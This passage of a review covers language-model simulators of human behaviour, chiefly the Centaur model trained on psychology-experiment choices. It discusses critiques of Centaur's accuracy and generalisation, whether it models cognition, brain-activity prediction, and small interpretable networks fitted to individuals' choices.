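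### Other explanations for the gain

HumanLM may have improved because its feedback was more detailed, regardless of what the feedback was about. Wu and colleagues' analysis is compatible with this. During training, the model rewarded for responses alone seemed to get stuck, with state scores that stayed in a narrow range. HumanLM's average range was 23% wider for state scores and 104% wider for response scores, which they attribute to clearer signals about what to try next. Any sensible way of dividing a comment into parts might provide such signals.

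A direct test would replace the six states with six features unrelated to the mind, such as which facts the comment includes or whether it contains a question. The judge would score these features the same way, over the same number of attempts. If the gain remained, beliefs and feelings would not be its cause.

Studies of other simulators give some support to the feedback explanation. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which a model receives written feedback on its attempts, produces improved versions and learns from both. The method clearly outperformed standard reinforcement learning, especially on open-ended writing and longer conversations.

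The way a judge scores the response matters too. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a similarity reward adapted from HumanLM and another with a reward for responses that a judge could not tell from the real user's. When people tried to pick the real user's message in a chat, they chose the second model's message 57% of the time and the similarity model's 50% of the time. On Reddit there was no clear difference. The two models' responses were about equally similar to what users had written. Neither model was trained to match states, so the experiment shows only that other changes to the reward can help.

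*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of inferred states. It compares models of three sizes fine-tuned on real conversations with chatbots, with and without an inferred state before each user message. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these states, which included the user's thoughts, a rating of the chatbot's last answer and whether the user's reaction was critical.

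With the inferred states, all three models predicted users' real words better. For the largest, perplexity fell from 3.30 to 3.11. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each next piece of text. But all three became slightly worse at criticizing the chatbot when real users did. On a measure that counts both missed criticisms and false alarms, the largest model fell from 73.8 to 69.9 out of 100. Naous and colleagues suggest that the inferred thoughts made the models too cautious about complaining. Adding states can therefore make a model better at predicting people's wording but worse at predicting what they do. These models simulate users in general, so the effect on a model of one person could differ.

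HumanLM's gain also doesn't seem to extend far beyond its own benchmark. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the SOUL-Index, a collection of tasks covering conversation, social situations, reasoning about other minds, role play and judgment. HumanLM scored 49.6, and the model it started from scored 49.7. Tasks from Humanual are only one part of the index (*OdysSim*, 2026), so HumanLM may well have improved only on online comments.

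Phan and colleagues' simulator was trained on the thoughts people reported in Jin and colleagues' study. It scored 65.7, compared with 50.5 for the model it started from. Its training also included ordinary conversations and practice at 13 realistic behaviors, such as withholding information, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the thoughts. Training on reported thoughts avoids HumanLM's main limit because the states come from the people themselves, although people do not always know their own reasons.

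### A separate model for each cluster of people

Dahiya's Mixture-of-Minds approach also trains on inferred feelings, but by imitation rather than by reward. The system, Anacreon, models small merchants who take card payments in person. It first sorts writers into clusters by how similar their public texts are, then fine-tunes a separate set of added parameters for each cluster. Before answering, each model writes the chain-of-emotion introduced earlier. If s is the question or situation, c the chain and r the response, the model learns

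p(c, r | s) = p(c | s) × p(r | s, c)

so it first predicts the feelings and then predicts a response that follows from them. For Rosa, the chain might go from surprise at the news to a childhood memory and then to sadness.

Dahiya reports a median accuracy of 0.775 across clusters, equivalent to an average error of 0.9 points on a five-point scale. That accuracy is higher than the 0.717 that Toubia and colleagues first reported for their twins and the 0.748 in the 19 later studies. But the people and questions were different, and Dahiya describes the comparison as only indicative. The item-mean baseline reached 0.769 in those 19 studies.

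The test answers also came from a language model, which Dahiya used to turn people's public writing into survey questions with known answers. The accuracy score therefore measures agreement with an interpretation of the text, not with answers that merchants gave to a survey. About 90% of the rating-scale answers were positive at first, so Dahiya included every question with a non-neutral answer in both a positive and a negative wording to prevent a model from scoring well by always agreeing. A model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale would still score 0.75 when the right answer is "agree" or "disagree", and 0.5 when it is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". How good 0.775 is therefore depends on how many answers were extreme.

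Anacreon's results are compatible with HumanLM's, but they add little evidence that inferred feelings improve prediction. The clustering, the separate models and the balanced wording could each have raised accuracy, and Dahiya reports no version without the chain-of-emotion. The models learned to predict the chains well, with a median perplexity of about 6, but another model had written those chains. Anacreon also learns what the members of a cluster have in common, and Dahiya says it does not profile any one person. To test whether the inferred feelings matter, Dahiya could train models on the same clusters and questions without the chain, then compare both versions' answers with the merchants' own.

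## Predicting choices in psychology experiments: the case of Centaur

Centaur learned from what people did, whereas HumanLM and Anacreon learned from written text and from beliefs and feelings that other models had inferred from it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They report that it predicts people's choices better than the specialized models psychologists had built for those experiments, and they present it as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Some critics doubt that Centaur is as accurate as it seems. Others argue that even perfect accuracy would not make it a model of how people think.

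### Turning experiments into text

The team wrote out each participant's session in English, from the instructions to the last response, and called the collection Psych-101. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens. A typical line describes a tree with many leaves and few branches, and records that the participant pressed J to reject it and that planting it would have earned 50 points. Other experiments involve gambling, memory or sorting objects into categories.

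Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these only to predict the participants' responses, so Centaur did not learn to write the rest of the text, such as instructions and results.

To predict someone's 21st choice, Centaur receives the instructions, the first 20 trials with that person's choices and the results, and the start of the 21st trial. It assigns a probability to each possible response. Before the 22nd trial, the researchers add the person's real 21st choice to the text, whatever probability Centaur had assigned to it. Psych-101 mostly leaves out facts such as age and personality, so nearly all of Centaur's information about an individual comes from that person's behavior earlier in the same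 session.

### How well Centaur predicts

The score is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T

where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the choices the person really made on trials 1 to T. Lower is better. If a model gave those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the NLL is (0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11)/3, or 0.34. A model that always gives two options equal chances scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive, because a choice to which the model gave a probability of only 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum.

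Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
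| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the cognitive models on all but one of the familiar experiments, though not by a huge margin. Its NLL of 0.44 means that it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64 (e^−0.44), compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models.

The other three tests differ progressively more from the training data. The first changes the story of a task in Psych-101, so that participants search for treasure by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The second adds a third option to a kind of gambling task that mostly had two options in the training data. The cognitive model, with parameters from the two-option version, did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. The third uses questions based on the American law school admission test, and the team had deliberately excluded logical reasoning from the training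 data. Centaur also scored better than Llama on six other kinds of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although the difference on one could be due to chance.

### A handicap for the older models

Many of the cognitive models describe learning with a rule like this one, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

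Suppose two people value a slot machine at 0.5 and then win 1 point on it. The one with a learning rate α of 0.5 now values it at 0.75, and the one with an α of 0.1 values it at 0.55. Psychologists usually estimate each person's α from some of that person's choices, then test the model on the rest of those choices.

Binz and colleagues wanted to predict the choices of people who were not in the training data, so they estimated one set of parameters for everyone. A shared α of 0.3 would suit neither of these two players. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, though they followed the same procedure to keep their results comparable. Centaur avoids this problem because it can infer from the first 20 trials how quickly a player reacts to a win.

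In a further analysis of two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each answer without the person's earlier ones. It then did only about as well as the cognitive models, which suggests that its lead in those experiments came from using what the person had already done. That ability is useful for predicting individuals, but the lead isn't evidence that Centaur has a better account of how people in general weigh a gamble. Cognitive models fitted to each person might also have narrowed it.

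### Following a person and playing alone

Pilar, an invented participant, chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Machine A pays out 80% of the time and machine B 20%, but after 50 trials the rates swap without warning. She plays A for the first 55 trials, notices that it is paying out less often, and plays B for the remaining 45.

A very simple rule predicts that Pilar will repeat her last choice. After her first choice there are 99 to predict, and the rule gets 98 of them right, missing only her switch on trial 56. But if the rule is used to play the game, starting with A, it repeats its own last choice and so never switches. On average it wins 40 times in the first half and 10 times in the second, a total of 50, while someone who plays as Pilar did can expect to win 77 times.

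The rule does not use wins or losses. It predicts Pilar's choices well because they already reflect what she has learned, and it receives each one before predicting the next. Namazova and colleagues use an example like this to distinguish *predictive performance* from *generative performance*. Predictive performance is how accurately a model forecasts a person's next choice from their real choices so far. Generative performance is how human a model's choices look when it runs alone and receives only its own earlier choices.

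They don't require a simulator to work as people do. AlphaFold, the program in their title, predicts the shape of a protein without modeling how the protein folds, and they would accept a simulated participant on the same terms. Their objection is about behavior. They tested it in three tasks:

- The reversal task is the one Pilar played. Centaur's training included a similar task with several reversals.
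- In the horizon task, which was also in the training data, participants first make four choices as instructed between two options. They then have either one free choice or six. With six left, people more often try the option they know less about, because they can still use what they learn.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by color, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur was not fine-tuned on this test.

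| Task | Predicting the next choice | Running alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Better than Llama | A weak shift to the better machine, and none in some runs |
| Horizon | About as good as the cognitive model | No sign of the extra exploration when more choices remain |
| Card sorting | Worse than the cognitive model | Many more errors than people make |

In the reversal task, Centaur sometimes behaved much like the repetition rule and stayed with one machine throughout, while in other runs it kept switching between the two as if at random. Llama predicted people's choices less well but adapted to the reversal more convincingly when it made its own choices. Perhaps fine-tuning trained Centaur to rely on people's tendency to repeat themselves, which works only when it has a person's earlier choices to go on.

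For the reversal task, Namazova and colleagues generated the choices with a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard model of human learning, instead of collecting them from people. The result therefore shows that Centaur differs from that model, and only indirectly that it differs from humans. The data for the other two tasks came from human participants.

### The developers' own simulations

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone, which they describe as a much stronger test than prediction. They reported good results in three experiments. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78. In the spaceship task, some people plan ahead and others repeat rewarded choices, and Centaur's runs showed the same mixture. In the third experiment, participants predict how someone else will play an economic game. Centaur correctly predicted human players 64% of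 the time but an artificial player only 35% of the time, and people show the same pattern.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur behaved like people on the horizon task, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't. This may be partly because they measured different things. Suppose a person makes good choices 50% of the time at first and improves steadily to 90% by the end, while a model makes good choices 70% of the time throughout. Their average scores will be about the same, but only the person has learned. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from trial to trial, which would reveal such a difference. However, Binz and colleagues also estimated how strongly Centaur favored the less familiar option and found a level similar to people's, which is harder to reconcile with the missing horizon effect.

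The disagreement matters most when a researcher tries out an experiment on Centaur before recruiting anyone, which is one of the uses Binz and colleagues propose. The researcher then has no human choices to give the model, so its good predictive performance is little help.

### Whether Centaur uses the task or only the earlier choices

If repetition predicts so much, Centaur might be accurate because it uses patterns in people's responses, while making little use of the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) raised this possibility, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it by changing the text Centaur receives. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and tried three changes: deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the person's earlier choices,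 and replacing the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when given only the earlier choices, and on all four when given no instructions or the misleading ones. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also report that it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it made some use of what they removed.

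The order to answer J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur had to predict the choices of people who had never received the order. After a few trials, the text showed a participant who pressed other keys as well, so a good forecaster would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order and would disregard it when predicting the next choice. Having Centaur generate all the choices itself under the same order would be more revealing. A person given that order would presumably press J every time, and a simulated participant should do the same.

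Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed information more gradually and in many more experiments. They fine-tuned smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur and measured how much of their advantage over random guessing survived:

retention = (ln k − NLL with altered text) / (ln k − NLL with full text)

where k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the score for random guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.693. If a model scores 0.443 with the full text and 0.493 with the altered text, retention is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing.

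| Text the models received | Average retention in 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices and a list of the allowed responses | −0.26 |

As in Liu and Ding's tests, deleting the instructions did little harm. But hiding what participants had seen and the feedback they had received eliminated the models' advantage, so on average the earlier choices were not enough. This result and Xie and Zhu's can both be right. Oh and Gobet's experiments included two in which Xie and Zhu had found that earlier choices help a lot with prediction. The two studies agree on those, but the finding doesn't hold for most of the other experiments.

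A score below random guessing also suggests that the altered text disrupted the models' predictions, since a model that only lacked information could have scored 0 by giving every option an equal chance. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from unfamiliar lines like "you see a shape", which never occur in training. A model trained from the start on earlier choices alone would show more clearly how much those choices can predict.

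Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. One would expect both results from models that have learned something about how each task works.

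These results are evidence against the claim that such models merely continue a sequence of key presses, but they don't show that the models use the information as people do. Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, not on Centaur.

### Remembering 256 digits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, ones that a model without human limits would probably fail. When they tried some, it behaved in ways no person could. O'Grady (2025) reports in the news article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people commonly manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, Bowers could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond.

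The first result follows from how language models work. Centaur receives all the digits as text and can use any part of that text when it produces the next word. Nothing in its design makes the tenth digit harder to retrieve than the third. Centaur can learn to imitate forgetting from examples of people forgetting in its training data, but the imitation can disappear on a new test that falls outside those examples.

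In one experiment in Psych-101, participants press a button for one color and do nothing for another, and the transcript gives the time of each press, such as 753 milliseconds. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that any response time from Centaur is just the next piece of text it predicts. When Centaur gives a response time of "1 millisecond", the number doesn't measure how long its computation took, but it is still a bad prediction because no human presses a button that fast.

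Binz and colleagues studied response times differently, by checking whether people were slower when Centaur's probabilities were closer to even, since people tend to take longer over choices that could easily go either way. They were slower, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models' uncertainty. This shows that Centaur's probabilities contain some information about how hard people find a choice. The finding is compatible with Bowers's result because the two tests concern different outputs, and only Binz and colleagues' test uses situations like those in the training data.

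Centaur did predict choices in several new experiments, so Bowers's conclusion that researchers can't trust it to generalize beyond its training data is too broad. But the memory result is also evidence about how Centaur produces its answers. If a person can recall only about seven digits and a model can recall more, the model is not remembering the digits the way the person does.

### New evidence from a larger dataset

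Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that when the Nature paper came out, Binz said the research community needed to validate Centaur independently and that this was "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". In 2026, Live Science asked the developers about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication.

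In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested Centaur more widely using Psych-201, a new dataset of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. On tasks that were not part of its training, Centaur again predicted people better than the model it started from. The average effect size was 0.28, meaning the improvement was a little over a quarter of the typical spread in the scores. Centaur's ability to handle new experiments therefore extended beyond the handful its developers had picked for the first paper.

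Oh and Gobet's results with smaller models are less encouraging about how far this kind of training carries over. On new participants in familiar experiments, size barely mattered. With enough added parameters, a fine-tuned model of 0.6 billion parameters matched one of 70 billion, and all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. On 18 experiments from Psych-201 that none of the fine-tuned models had trained on, only three of the fourteen beat it, and the larger models were clearly better. Two models with almost identical scores on familiar experiments can therefore differ a lot on new ones, so the 0.44 in the Nature paper is a poor guide to how well Centaur will predict choices in an experiment nobody has run before.

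Binz and colleagues also used Psych-201 to test personas. They gave several language models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available, before the transcript of the session. The effect on predictions was close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.02. It remained small in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behavior.

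This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose twins improved considerably with more information about a person. But their twins were given long interviews, and the survey asked about people's lives and opinions. A questionnaire score is probably much less useful for predicting which slot machine someone will play next. The models in the newer study also had the person's earlier choices in the same session, which may already have contained most of the information the persona could add.

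Psych-101 and Psych-201 cannot show whether Centaur captures anything lasting about an individual because, as Oh and Gobet note, no participant in either dataset appears in more than one experiment. Centaur's predictions may reflect that a participant is slow to abandon a losing slot machine, but nobody can check whether this helps it predict how she sorts cards. A test would require the same people to do many different tasks.

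The main finding of the Psych-201 study is that base models, which have learned only to predict text, predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step, and it produces the assistants that most digital twins are built on. The base models' advantage was small, but it grew over four generations of the Qwen models, from an effect size of 0.02 to 0.16. Reasoning tasks showed some of the largest differences, possibly because post-training rewards correct answers and people often give incorrect ones. This may partly explain why the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were too rational. Centaur's improvement shows that further training can also make a model more like people, if the training data records what people do.

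### A model of behavior without cognition

If a later version of Centaur forgot digits as people do, adapted to reversals on its own and predicted choices in every new experiment, Namazova and colleagues would have their simulated participant, but Bowers and colleagues would still ask what psychologists had learned from it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same correct time as an analog one. Opening the digital clock reveals nothing about the analog clock's gears.

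Orr and colleagues develop this objection, calling Centaur a step toward "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". In their view, a theory of cognition proposes mechanisms, such as a memory store that loses items over time, and explains behavior by how these mechanisms work together. Allen Newell called for theories that would do this for many tasks at once, and researchers have since developed two prominent systems of this kind, ACT-R and Soar. No one has identified parts of Centaur that correspond to memory, attention or planning, so Orr and colleagues see no route from it to such a theory.

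They also argue that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as they age, but a language model fine-tuned on invented data with this pattern would probably learn it easily. And if Centaur predicted badly, researchers wouldn't know whether the problem was the data, the training method, the network's design or some of its 70 billion parameters. When a theory fails, they at least know which of its assumptions to reconsider. The paper's title describes Centaur with the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong".

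In one experiment, Centaur predicted human players' moves better than an artificial player's. This partly answers Orr and colleagues' argument, because it shows that the trained model is biased toward human behavior and doesn't fit all behavior equally well. But their argument is about what the method could have learned, and a bias that comes from the training data doesn't affect that.

Orr and colleagues also criticize the developers' claim that Centaur meets most of Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind, one of which is learning from the environment. They distinguish the training process, which changed Centaur's parameters, from the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed during an experiment. Centaur can adjust to earlier trials only while they remain in the text it receives, whereas Pilar could come back a week later and remember which machine had given her poor results.

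More experiments could settle two further points about the evidence. First, the Nature paper did not compare Centaur with ACT-R or Soar, the models that Newell's followers would put forward. Second, participants saw colors on a screen, while Centaur read sentences about colors. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has given people the written version to see whether they respond the same way. If they don't, Centaur is predicting behavior in one task from a description of another.

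Binz and colleagues claim less than some of this criticism suggests. They end their paper by saying that the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory, which concedes that it isn't one yet. They have used it to help find simpler decision rules, and they report that fine-tuning made its internal activity a better predictor of brain scans. Oh and Gobet, who accept that these models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated", propose a similar role. A model that predicts very well gives an estimate of how much of people's behavior is predictable. If a theory of the same task predicts much less, it has missed some regularity in the choices.

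Orr and colleagues' objection doesn't rule out that use, because a model can reveal inadequacies in psychologists' proposed mechanisms without containing mechanisms itself. But it depends on accurate predictions, so the doubts about shortcuts and new experiments still apply, and Oh and Gobet trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiment a model has trained on. Psychologists also still have to supply the explanation, and if they find a better theory this way, the evidence for it will have to come from tests of that theory rather than from Centaur's score.

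## Evidence from inside models and from how people decide

Centaur's scores come from comparing predicted choices with actual ones. Researchers can learn more about how people decide by recording what they do before they choose, and more about how a model makes its predictions by examining what it computes before it answers.

| What matches | What the match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
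| The information a person and a model look up, and the order | Both use similar information | How they combine it |
| Brain activity and a model's internal activity | The model contains information related to what the brain is doing | Whether the model uses that information, and how |
| A person's choices and a rule read from a small network | The rule is a good candidate for how the person decides | Whether another rule fits as well |
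| The effect of changing one internal state and the effect of the same consideration on the person | That part of the process is similar | Whether the rest is |

### What people look at before they choose

Suppose a woman can choose between two gambles. Gamble A pays $40 or $30 with equal chances, and gamble B pays $60 or $5 with equal chances. If she multiplies each payout by its probability and adds the results, A is worth $35 and B $32.50, so she picks A.

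She might instead use the priority heuristic, a rule that Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006. She would first compare the lowest payouts and stop if they differed by at least a tenth of the highest payout. Here $30 and $5 differ by more than $6, so she picks A again. If the lowest payouts had been closer, she would have compared their probabilities, and then perhaps the highest payouts.

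Her choice is the same either way, but the two rules require different information. She has to connect each payout with its probability to work out what a gamble is worth. When she uses the heuristic, she mostly moves between the gambles to compare their lowest payouts. The program Mouselab can record how she moves between the numbers by hiding each one behind a box that opens only when she clicks on it.

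*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) tested the heuristic in this way. The test broke the heuristic down into steps such as reading and calculating, according to *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011). The steps implied, for example, that people should look at the lowest payouts more often and for longer than the highest. The heuristic explained some of the differences in attention to payouts, but not why people moved so often between a payout and its probability.

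Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, counted 28 tests of the priority heuristic in earlier work. Eleven matched the heuristic's predictions, three contradicted them and 14 had no clear result. The four researchers, three of whom had invented the heuristic, argue that every model will deviate from the data somewhere, so researchers should ask whether a rival model does better.

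In their first experiment, 40 students made 24 choices between gambles. The heuristic predicted 62.6% of the choices and the best of the models that weigh payouts by probability predicted 58.9%, so the choices did little to separate them. The order in which students opened the boxes was more informative. In problems like the one above, where the first comparison is enough, the moves between boxes were:

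| Move | Heuristic predicts | Weighing predicts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a payout to its probability, or back | 50% | 57% | 36% |
| Another move within the same gamble | 25% | 29% | 19% |
| To the same item in the other gamble | 25% | 14% | 24% |

The heuristic was closer on all three, and also in the problems that require more comparisons. But neither model closely matched how often students opened each box. The heuristic implies that people should look more often when they need more comparisons, yet the average number of looks fell slightly, from 13.2 to 11.9.

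These predictions also depend on the assumption that people first read every box, one gamble at a time. Both models did worse when Pachur and colleagues assumed instead that people read from left to right. A mismatch may therefore come from a wrong assumption about reading rather than a wrong theory of the decision.

Someone who looks at a number frequently may not give it much weight. How often students looked at a number depended mainly on how similar the gambles were. The clearest conclusion comes when someone never looks at a piece of information, because they can't have used a decision process that requires it.

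A language model receives the whole problem as text, so it leaves no comparable record of what it looked at. Researchers could create one by making the model ask for information. In active information search, participants get only a bare description of a situation and have to ask questions to learn more. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that people often don't ask about probabilities and instead look for ways to control what happens. Researchers could give a digital twin the same bare description and compare its questions with the person's. If both asked only about ways to avoid a loss, that would be better evidence of a similar process than a matching choice, although the twin and the person might still use the answers differently.

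### Predicting brain activity from a model's activations

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in different parts of the brain. Centaur's developers used existing scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task.

In its best-known version, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The player then picks one of two aliens there, each with a slowly changing chance of handing over treasure. Suppose a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while one who plans ahead will take the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. The people in the scanner played versions with a different story.

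Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. According to the developers' preprint, *Centaur*, they recorded these before each choice and after each result, then compressed them into a shorter list. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression:

predicted activity = b + w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k

where a₁ to a_k are the compressed activations, and b and the weights w₁ to w_k are fitted to the scans. They fitted the regression to two parts of each scanning session and tested it on the third.

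Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than those of Llama, the model it was built from, and much better than the variables of a traditional cognitive model. Da Pelo and colleagues put Centaur's highest correlation at about 0.37, or 14% of the variation. Centaur's developers also used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences. On these scans, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, and the gain was not statistically significant for any single layer.

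Fine-tuning on choices therefore made Centaur's activations more useful for predicting brain activity in a decision task. But the regression uses whatever information in the activations helps, whether or not Centaur uses it to predict choices. Centaur also did best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. Any model that predicts button presses well could do well there, however it makes its predictions.

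Centaur also predicted activity in the accumbens, a region that responds to unexpected rewards, better than Llama did. Button presses are less likely to explain that result. Even so, a model could contain information about whether a reward was surprising without learning from the surprise as a person does.

### High correlations without training on the task

In their LAPITHS study, Da Pelo and colleagues tested how easy it is to get a high correlation with brain data. They asked general-purpose language models to play the two-step task and write out predicted activity for 14 brain regions at each choice. The prompt included example values for every region. The average correlation with human scans was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

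These figures measure something different from Centaur's much lower 0.37. Suppose three regions have activity of 3.2, 1.9 and 1.1 at one choice and 2.8, 2.1 and 0.9 at the next. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 both times has a correlation of 0.99 with each set, because the same region is always the most active. But it doesn't predict how activity changes between choices. Centaur's developers fitted and tested each region separately, so their score depends on those changes.

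Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not comparable and that their models may have reproduced the pattern in the example. Scoring the example values themselves, repeated for every choice, would be a simple check. If they also reached about 0.9, the models would have added almost nothing. The experiment is a good reason to be cautious about correlations across brain regions, but it doesn't show that untrained models match the brain as well as Centaur does.

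The study's comparison of choices has a similar problem. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose models a file about the task and calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 300 human choices (lower is better).

| Model | NLL |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| General-purpose models with the file | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Random guessing | 0.69 |

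Ordinary models nearly matched Centaur without its training when the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure on each trial, which no participant knows before choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the NLL rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, so the models did little or no better than guessing.

The NLLs also come from different methods. Centaur gives a probability for each choice directly, while Da Pelo and colleagues estimated the other models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times. They used a setting that normally makes a model repeat its most likely answer, so the estimates may not closely reflect the probabilities the models assigned. They call the comparison approximate. Given the effect of removing the treasure information, the comparison is very weak evidence that Centaur's training was unnecessary.

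### Scoring how plausible a mechanism is

The Minimal Cognitive Grid is the part of LAPITHS that deals with mechanism most directly. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match

Centaur scores 0.96 on performance match, which measures how closely a model's choices and mistakes resemble people's. It scores 0.37 on generality, the range of abilities a model has, because it handles numbers, reasoning and language but cannot see or move.

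For structure, Da Pelo and colleagues took four requirements from theories of how people do the two-step task, and they judged that Centaur meets only one:

- It must update the value of each option after every result (not met).
- It must work out the value of each ship from where the ship usually goes (not met).
- It must keep information available between the first choice and the result (met).
- It must have a limited memory, as people do (not met).

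This gives a structure score of 0.17 and a total of 0.42. The grid usefully prevents a model from earning a high score through accurate predictions alone. The verdict on memory is also well supported, since Centaur could recall up to 256 digits.

The verdicts on the first two requirements are much less certain. Centaur's parameters stay fixed during the task, so the researchers reason that it can't update values. But its activations change with every new result in the text, and it could keep a running estimate of each option's value in them. The researchers also state that Centaur has no explicit representation of where the ships go, but they didn't examine its activations. Finding running value estimates in Centaur would raise the total to 0.59, and finding that it also calculates with the ships' usual destinations would raise it to 0.75.

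Da Pelo and colleagues changed the weights by 30% and got totals between 0.32 and 0.51, but they did not change the yes-or-no verdicts. The grid therefore mostly turns a prior judgment about Centaur's mechanism into a number.

Other parts of the scoring are also odd. Half of the generality score depends on sensing and movement, which have little to do with choosing a spaceship. For accuracy, the researchers used a cognitive model's NLL of 0.58 as a stand-in for human performance. The formula penalizes any difference from 0.58, so Centaur, at 0.51, loses points for predicting people more accurately. The study also gives no total for the cognitive model, so there is nothing to compare Centaur's total of 0.42 with.

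### Networks small enough to read

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, which makes it very hard to find out how it reaches a prediction. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar took the opposite approach in a paper published in *Nature* in 2025. They fitted tiny recurrent neural networks to the choices of individual people and animals. A recurrent network keeps a few numbers as its memory and updates them after each trial:

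new memory = f(old memory, choice, reward)

Training finds the function f that best predicts the subject's next choice, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance how the subject learns.

Mattar (2025) reports that the networks had only one to four units, each holding one number. Across six tasks in which subjects learn from rewards, they predicted individuals' choices better than dozens of classical cognitive models did, and networks with two to four units were often the best. Larger networks predicted no better in these tasks, according to a UC San Diego article about the research, *How Do We Reach Decisions?*

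A network with one unit is simple enough to graph. Suppose the unit holds the value that Pilar, the invented player from the slot machine example, gives to machine A. A researcher can plot how much this value changes after a win against its value before the win. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2, a win raises a value of 0.5 by 0.1 and a value of 0.9 by 0.02, and the plot is a straight line. If the network fitted to Pilar's choices produces a curve that is flat up to 0.7 and then drops sharply, she may be learning by a different rule. The researcher can write that rule as an equation and test it in a new experiment.

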